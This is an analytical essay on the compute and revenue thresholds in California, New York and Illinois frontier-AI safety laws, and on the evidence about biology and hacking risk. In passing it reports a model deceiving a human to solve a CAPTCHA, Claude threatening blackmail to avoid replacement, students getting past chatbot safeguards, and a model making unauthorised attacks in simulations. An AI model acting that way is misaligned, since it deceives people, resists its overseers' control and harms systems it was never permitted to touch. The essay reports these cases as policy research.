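SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

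Under these conditions, if criminals used a model to steal $2 billion in 10,000 separate frauds, no single incident would reach the threshold. If a hacker directed a model step by step through a power grid attack that killed 60 people, the attack would probably not qualify either, because a human supervised it.

The definition also leaves out information that people can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model of any size, so SB 53 measures marginal risk against a world without such models. The marginal risk test in the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a developer point to a smaller, uncovered model that gave out the same information, but SB 53 requires a source such as a textbook or website. This prevents each developer from excusing its model by pointing to the last one. A large model can therefore pose a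 catastrophic risk under the law even if a small, exempt model poses the same one.

A critical safety incident is narrower still. It covers:

- someone gaining access to a model's weights (its parameters), or altering or stealing them, where this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

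Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The legislature wanted incident reports so that the state could respond when dangerous abilities emerge. But a company whose model has been stolen does not have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, and by then a warning is much less useful. This gap in the reporting rule became important in the summer of 2026, when models broke into outside systems without injuring anyone. The risk summaries provide better early evidence, although the developer writes them.

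### How the bill became narrower

Wiener's bill was originally broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a version with a single tier based on compute alone. At that stage, Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. He also agreed to yearly independent audits from 2030.

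By September the revenue threshold was $500 million and the bill no longer required audits. The same committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists both among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who finds a danger has less protection than an employee who does.

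| Feature | July 2025, with committee amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million, with light duties below it |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's general-purpose models, unless it explained why some posed no material risk | Only models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Changing the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation |
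| Stolen weights | Always an incident | An incident only if someone dies or is injured |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out or assisting one | Carrying one out without meaningful human oversight |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last row is the only one in which the law became broader.

A higher revenue threshold delays the heavier duties for a growing company. A company whose sales double every year takes about two years and four months to grow from $100 million to $500 million, and it could train several frontier models in that time. The September analysis contains no evidence that companies in this range are safer than larger ones, and it explains the two tiers by the larger companies' resources.

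In July the committee had defended audits, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It had also accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, which was why the bill already delayed the audit requirement until 2030.

What happened to the attorney general's power matters more for the question of proof. The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" from 2027 onwards to keep up with the technology. But if poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report this to the legislature with a proposal, and could not have regulated them without a new law.

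Under the enacted version, the California Department of Technology reviews the evidence and recommends changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. The committee expected the recommendations might include tests of ability as well as compute and revenue. But the department must keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers. The statute no longer requires any official to tell the legislature if small developers become dangerous.

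One argument for leaving the decision with the legislature is that developers could have challenged an agency regulation that widened the class, and the agency would then have had to defend its evidence. Courts usually require almost no evidence when a legislature makes such a change itself. Legislation is slower, though, because each change needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature.

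### The evidence behind the California law

In both analyses, the committee asked whether there is "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur" because of a large developer's frontier model.

As part of its answer, the committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots for an hour, got past their safeguards, and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to make them. It also cited a drug-design model that proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Its other examples were a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a human would solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced.

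This is fair evidence that AI models can be dangerous, but it is odd support for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first three cases date from 2022 and 2023, before anyone had officially reported a model that large, and no version of the bill would have covered the small, specialised drug-design model. The committee was extrapolating from weaker systems, which is reasonable if danger grows with compute, but it had no comparison of models above and below the threshold.

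In its findings, the legislature refers cautiously to "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, and cites the California Report and hearing testimony as reflecting advances that could create them. It also finds that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. This last finding supports a disclosure duty quite directly, whether or not any model is dangerous.

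The legislature also found that models from smaller or less advanced developers, which the law does not cover, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need further laws.

With this finding, the legislature conceded that a model is not safe just because its developer is small or it is behind the frontier, and that the law may become underinclusive, but not that it already was. The words "in the future" imply that smaller developers posed no comparable danger in 2025, and the findings cite no evidence for that. The neighbouring finding gives a different reason for the exemption, to avoid burdening smaller companies.

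In an ordinary equal-treatment case the admission would not hurt the state's defense, since legislatures may address a problem one step at a time. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could quote it to show that the state knew its threshold would miss dangerous models. The state would answer that it had promised to revisit the threshold, and the yearly review makes that answer more credible.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto. In 2024 he objected that small models might prove as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, but a year later he signed a bill with the same compute threshold and an added revenue test. The best explanation is that the new bill's duties were much lighter. A gap in a disclosure law deprives the public of some information, which is less serious than leaving some dangerous models out of a law that limits their release.

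### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test. An earlier State Senate text defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026.

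The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this as narrowing the class, which is true for start-ups. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and earned $100 million would have had the full duties under the old test, but has only the light ones under the new. The change can also bring in high-revenue companies. One that trained a single model just above 10^26 FLOP for $80 million would not have met the old test but meets the new one.

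The earlier text also addressed knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities. The final act does not mention it. A distilled model that took only 10^24 FLOP to train is therefore outside the law, even if it can do most of what the larger, covered model can.

Illinois passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table uses the final New York text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

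| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above 10^26 FLOP, including later tuning | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | Above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Exemptions | None for universities | New York colleges and universities doing academic research; Empire AI, a state research consortium | None for universities |
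| Duties on all frontier developers | Short report on each model; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements; whistleblower protection | Short report on each model; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Extra duties on large ones | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, fees and a yearly audit |
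| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Evidence in the findings | The California Report, hearing testimony and inconsistent reporting by developers | Inconsistent disclosure by developers; general "concern" about catastrophic risk | No findings |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

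New York's exemption for universities is unrelated to danger, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a university could do the same things as one trained by a company. The exemption matters in practice because many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so the revenue test would not exempt them. It covers only institutions in New York, so a California university whose model operated in New York could not claim it.

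The New York legislature copied most of California's findings but left out the one about smaller developers, along with its citation of the California Report. In Illinois, a separate bill repeated California's finding on smaller companies almost word for word, but the law that passed has no findings section.

Under rational-basis review, it makes no difference that Illinois has not yet assembled evidence for its law, because a legislature does not have to explain its reasons. If a court applied a stricter test, Illinois would have to assemble that evidence during the lawsuit.

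The Illinois audits could improve the evidence, within limits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents and describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. If that framework sets a lax standard for biological weapons and the developer meets it, the audit can report no problems.

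New York's way of getting more information was to let a new office in its Department of Financial Services add reporting duties by regulation, for instance on what a company must disclose after an incident. Starting in 2028, the office can recommend changes to the law, but the act does not let it change either threshold itself.

### Drawing the line around the company

All three states combine a test of the model with a test of the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, made the fullest case for the company test in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. They would regulate the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, instead of starting from the compute used for each model. Those businesses could be identified by, for example, their spending on AI research and development.

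One of their reasons is that what a finished system can do depends less and less on its model's training run. Another is that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves. Weak security can let a thief copy any of its models, and its staff may rely on a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. A rule that takes effect when a particular model is released comes too late to prevent these dangers. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks as a whole instead of approving every loan.

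A company test is also easier to apply. A firm knows its spending and revenue before it plans a training run, and accountants check both, while outsiders can only roughly estimate training compute.

Rules based on developer size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised this objection to SB 53 in a letter that the committee printed. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and named DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. They also quoted the California Report's warning against judging developers by general measures of size.

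DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks. The model underlying R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold, and the extra training for R1 added little, so R1 would have fallen outside the class even without the revenue test. The groups' example is therefore an argument against the compute threshold, which their letter did not challenge. They also said the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but its lighter duties also apply to smaller frontier developers.

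The California Report also warned that a test based on company size would cover large manufacturers that were only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid this because a manufacturer's revenue matters only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. But requiring both conditions makes the laws more likely to miss a dangerous developer, because a developer that falls below either threshold isn't covered.

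Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument fits the July version of SB 53 better than the enacted law. The July version required a company that crossed the thresholds to account for all its general-purpose models, but the framework in the enacted law covers only those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to millions of people owes no risk summary for that model, however capable it is. The whistleblower section still protects employees who warn about catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

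Revenue also differs from the research spending Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. It identifies companies that can afford to comply. Spending on AI research would be a better guide to which companies are likely to build the next dangerous model. New York's original test, based on money spent on training, was closer to measuring research spending.

### How many companies, and at what cost

No official count of the covered companies exists yet. Starting in 2027, New York and Illinois will have to publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. California has no public register.

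Published counts conflict, partly because people count different things. Epoch AI's June 2025 count of 33 models from 12 developers uses the EU's lower threshold, so it is only an upper limit on the number of publicly known models above 10^26 at the time. The Californian committee named OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models, though R1 is far below the threshold in the bill the committee was analysing. The Daily Herald described the Illinois law as covering models that generate more than $500 million, but the threshold applies to the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates.

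A dozen developers were above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, roughly as many will be above 10^26 FLOP in early 2027, and fewer of them would also pass the revenue test.

There is little evidence on the cost of complying. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. If so, the added cost for those companies is mainly legal review, the quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, the audit. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it also wanted rivals held to the same duties. The business groups called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and the penalties excessive, but their letter as printed includes no estimate of compliance costs.

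California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. A large developer might save money by ignoring an expensive duty and paying the penalty, though this would damage its reputation and the state might count several violations.

A sharp threshold can also give firms a reason to stay just below it. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer doing so to avoid these laws, and the incentive at the revenue threshold looks weak. A company with $490 million in sales would have to turn customers away to avoid publishing documents that its competitors already publish. A developer would give up less by holding down compute, especially if it can improve its model in other ways.

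Deliberately stopping just below the threshold would also be very hard to detect. If a developer stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, an outside estimate with a factor-of-three error would range from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, so nobody could tell from it whether the developer had stayed under the threshold or gone well past it. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that firms are not doing this.

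### Federal action against the state laws

The states wrote these laws amid federal attempts to block them. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

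An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a federal agency sometimes can by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Otherwise the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or with the Constitution, for example because it burdens trade between states too heavily. That argument is about which government may act, so a state could win or lose it regardless of how strong the evidence is that frontier models are dangerous.

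As far as public reports show, neither Congress nor the courts had blocked any of the three laws by late October 2026. That month, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank often sceptical of regulation, discussed all three as enacted law and called mandatory transparency the right starting point. Only California's main duties were in force by then, so a challenge to the other two laws would have concerned duties that had not yet begun.

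Pritzker presented the federal pressure as a reason to act. When he signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws have created the confusion that opponents of state regulation predicted. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "a de facto national compliance standard", because the three laws are so similar and developers release the same models everywhere. The second description is more accurate for the thresholds, since all three states now use the same two numbers. The laws differ in their deadlines, fees and audits, but a company could satisfy most of these requirements by following the strictest version.

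The states also planned for federal rules. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting system if it is at least roughly as strict as their own. Illinois may do the same, but only if the federal system also requires independent audits. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress chose a different compute threshold, the department could therefore recommend it to the legislature without new evidence about which models are dangerous.

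## 2025 and 2026: whether training compute still tracks danger

Every law with a compute threshold is based on the assumption that the models trained with the most compute are the most likely to be dangerous. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, when the best language models also came from the largest training runs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a strong reason to doubt it, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

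If he is right, California's SB 53 requires no risk summary for most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026.

### How ability rises without larger training runs

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, such as better network designs, better training data and better methods of adjusting the parameters. Researchers often describe the gain in terms of effective compute:

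effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a base year

If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would be about as capable as a 2025 model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or a 2024 model trained with 4.5 × 10^26. The laws' thresholds apply to the 5 × 10^25 FLOP actually used, with no adjustment for efficiency.

Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in about seven months at the fastest. The earlier estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months works out at about 2.5-fold a year, slightly below this range.

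Better algorithms also help the largest runs. If a company trains two models in the same year with the same methods but uses ten times as much compute on one, the larger run should produce the more capable model. So compute can remain a fair guide to how one company's models rank in capability, even as a fixed threshold goes out of date. It is a worse guide across companies, because they use different methods and keep them secret.

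Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and danger. A model trained on a stronger model's answers, which often include worked reasoning, can pick up a skill with much less compute than the stronger model needed. Its own training compute is therefore a poor guide to where the skill came from.

After the first big stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that worked. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this stage teaches models skills including solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Those skills are very useful for hacking. California's threshold counts the compute for this stage, but two developers can get very different results from the same amount of compute.

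Finally, a finished model can do better if its user lets it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, normally limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task to compare results over time. In larger simulated attacks, it allows up to 100 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance would probably keep improving beyond that limit, and that recent models benefit most from a larger allowance.

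This extra computing is small compared with training. A model only needs the forward pass to answer, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time, 100 million tokens would take roughly:

2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than a ten-millionth of California's threshold. Legislators therefore could not fix the problem by adding the computing used in an attack to the training total, because the total would barely change even if the longer run determined whether the attack succeeded.

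In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the legal scholar Caputo (2025) warned that the new laws assumed ability came mainly from scaling up the first stage of training, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Caputo also thought that scaling might be reaching its limits. This second claim looks less accurate, since Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that larger initial training runs were still producing better models, although later techniques accounted for a growing share of the improvement.

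Erben and colleagues told the European Commission that the link between compute used in the first stage of training and a model's ability had weakened. They still considered compute the best measure available before a model's release. They had little data on the new reasoning models because DeepSeek was the only company building them that had shared detailed information about its training.

### What McCandlish disclosed

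In his statement, McCandlish disclosed figures about Anthropic's training runs that AI companies usually keep secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. He argued that people outside the company had overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

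He also said that compute remained essential to AI development, and that regulators should consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Anthropic had been asking for a lower threshold since June.

His statement covers most of the models but gives no total for any of them. Some used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, according to the wording quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the online forum LessWrong. That could mean 6 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^24, and the second figure would also put a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, so at least some of them probably fall between the two thresholds.

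The counting method is also only partly clear. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed in a later post that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which brings it closer to California's definition. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate artificial training data, which the European Commission would include, or how it treated a model that learned from another Claude model.

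The most important omission is which models were above the threshold. Even if most of the models released were below 10^26 FLOP, the most dangerous ones could all have been above it. In a reply to backslashN, a commenter named Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus had used less. If so, the threshold would still cover the company's most capable models. But this is an outsider's guess, and Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus models that now seem to be below the threshold.

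Anthropic has some interest in how people receive this disclosure, because it makes the company look efficient and supports a policy it already favoured. But McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed its training was more efficient than theirs. He said he could not see other companies' figures, so this comparison is only his impression.

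### Biology trials

To test whether training compute tracks danger, researchers would need to know how much compute went into training each model and what the model can do. Evidence about what models can do has improved a lot since 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and critics asked for studies of marginal risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment those critics wanted. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other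 76 had only the internet. Nobody received instructions beyond safety training and a session on how to use the models.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The groups were small and few people succeeded, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

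Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' notebooks and chats and found that wrong materials and methods helped explain the result, which some people had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which is 41 percent, compared with 21 percent if all 56 are counted.

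So part of the failure happened before the work required manual skill, and the models' bad advice contributed to it. The 41 percent may overstate how well the average novice would do, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence about the models of mid-2025 and weak evidence about current ones.

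AI helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices did not know how to get the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

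The two studies' results are consistent if AI had by then become good at answering questions and planning but still gave unreliable help with practical work. Neither study had a group that used only a smaller model, so they measure how much AI helps beyond internet access but cannot show how much more a model from a large training run helps than one from a small run.

More recent models score higher on the written tests. SecureBio, a research group that works on biological threats, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 percent on a virology test, while experts scored 21.6 percent. It scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than earlier models on two other tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner,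 2026) examines the gap between scores like these and an estimate of the chance that someone will cause real harm.

SecureBio also found that a model's safeguards can change with little change in its training compute. With the outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full public safeguards had always refused every such request. A compute threshold would treat all these versions alike, although they would pose very different risks to the public.

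### Hacking tests

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger in hacking, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. AISI built a network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level problems that no model could solve before April 2025.

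AISI has since tested newer models on harder networks. Cooling Tower was its second simulation, and Zero Energy is the hardest it has built.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
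| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. A technical fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

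The tests overstate what a member of the public could do with these models, because AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network either, and a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, one OpenAI model failed every time and two later ones succeeded in every completed run. An official who had seen only the first model's results would have had little warning that the later ones would succeed.

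Models have improved more steadily on shorter tasks. AISI measures how long a task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend predicted. The estimate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models could do nearly all of them.

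The training compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, doubling roughly every five to six months. We can't conclude that hacking ability simply follows compute, because the two trends cover different years and mostly different models, and many other things improved at the same time, including reinforcement learning and the use of longer reasoning. The later version of Mythos Preview also performed better than the earlier one, although ten attempts each are too few to tell how much better.

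If Nesov's guesses are right, Mythos Preview would be above California's threshold, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April test, would be below it. The threshold would then have covered the only model that could finish the attack at the time. Without figures from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can check the guesses.

Danger also depends on a model's restraint, since a capable model might attack a system that nobody told it to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The more capable model was less restrained in this case, but that reflects how OpenAI trained it as well as how much compute it used.

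### How far behind the other models are

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. A dangerous ability is therefore harder to contain in an open-weight model than in one that a company runs itself. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it.

The best estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). At AISI's February rate of progress, a lag of six and a half months would mean the open model could manage tasks about two-fifths as long as the best closed model could.

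Individual comparisons vary much more. In July 2026, American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In November, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model was only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited group of users, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests were four months apart and involved different models and tasks. They do suggest that a single test is poor evidence either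 that open models are harmless or that they have caught up.

The gap between closed and open-weight models indicates how long a dangerous ability is likely to stay with the few companies that reach it first. If the gap is six or seven months, a rule for those companies may allow time to prepare, but it will only briefly keep others from getting the ability. The gap does not measure the difference between models above and below a compute threshold, because some open-weight models come from very large training runs and, as McCandlish's statement shows, some closed models do not.

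Small, specialised models are a separate problem because they never needed much compute. Some developers withhold details of their biology models to make misuse harder, so AISI and SecureBio built a test of whether general-purpose models can recreate such tools from published information (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 77.9 to 106.6 percent of the published performance, depending on the tool. A model above the compute threshold can thus help someone build a specialised one far below it. This gives legislators a reason to regulate the large model, but a rule based on the threshold would not cover the small one.

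### Harms that need no frontier model

Most of the harm that people have suffered from AI does not require the newest or largest models. A fraudster needs only fluent text or a copied voice. Someone can make fake sexual images of a classmate with an image generator that runs on a home computer. Parents have sued chatbot companies after teenagers who had confided in the chatbots died by suicide. Whatever the courts decide about responsibility, a vulnerable person can form an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot that lacks expert knowledge of virology.

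For these harms, the design of a product, who is allowed to use it and how many people use it all matter more than training compute. A legislature that wanted to reduce fraud or protect children would have no good reason to exempt every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

These harms do not support the case for or against a frontier-only law such as SB 53, which is aimed at catastrophes, although people on both sides of the debate cite them. Supporters sometimes use them as proof that AI is already dangerous, but even a thousand cases of fraud are almost no evidence about whether a model could help somebody start an epidemic. Opponents sometimes use them as proof that lawmakers are worrying about the wrong models, but the ordinary harm that small models cause does not show that large ones cannot cause a catastrophe.

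### What a threshold would miss

The available evidence gives only a rough idea of how many dangerous models a compute threshold misses. An exact count would require a compute figure and a comparable test result for each model, and the compute figures for most of the leading models are missing.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including more than one that advanced the frontier. It is unknown how many of these models are dangerous in the sense of SB 53. OpenAI's two Astra models can clearly break into a fairly well-defended simulated network when their safeguards are off, but their training compute is unknown, so they could fall on either side of the threshold.

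A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss fewer dangerous models. McCandlish expected it to cover more Claude models, and no leading developer is known to have trained one of 2026's most capable general-purpose models with less compute than that. It would still miss specialised biology tools and models as efficient as DeepSeek's R1, and it would cover many older or weaker models that pose little danger.

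Both thresholds will miss more as algorithms improve. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach some dangerous ability today. The table shows how soon another developer using the best methods available at the time could reach the same ability below each threshold, at the slowest and fastest rates of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until below 10^26 | Time until below 10^25 |
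|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 8 months | About 2 years and 9 months |
| 60-fold | About 2 months | About 9 months |

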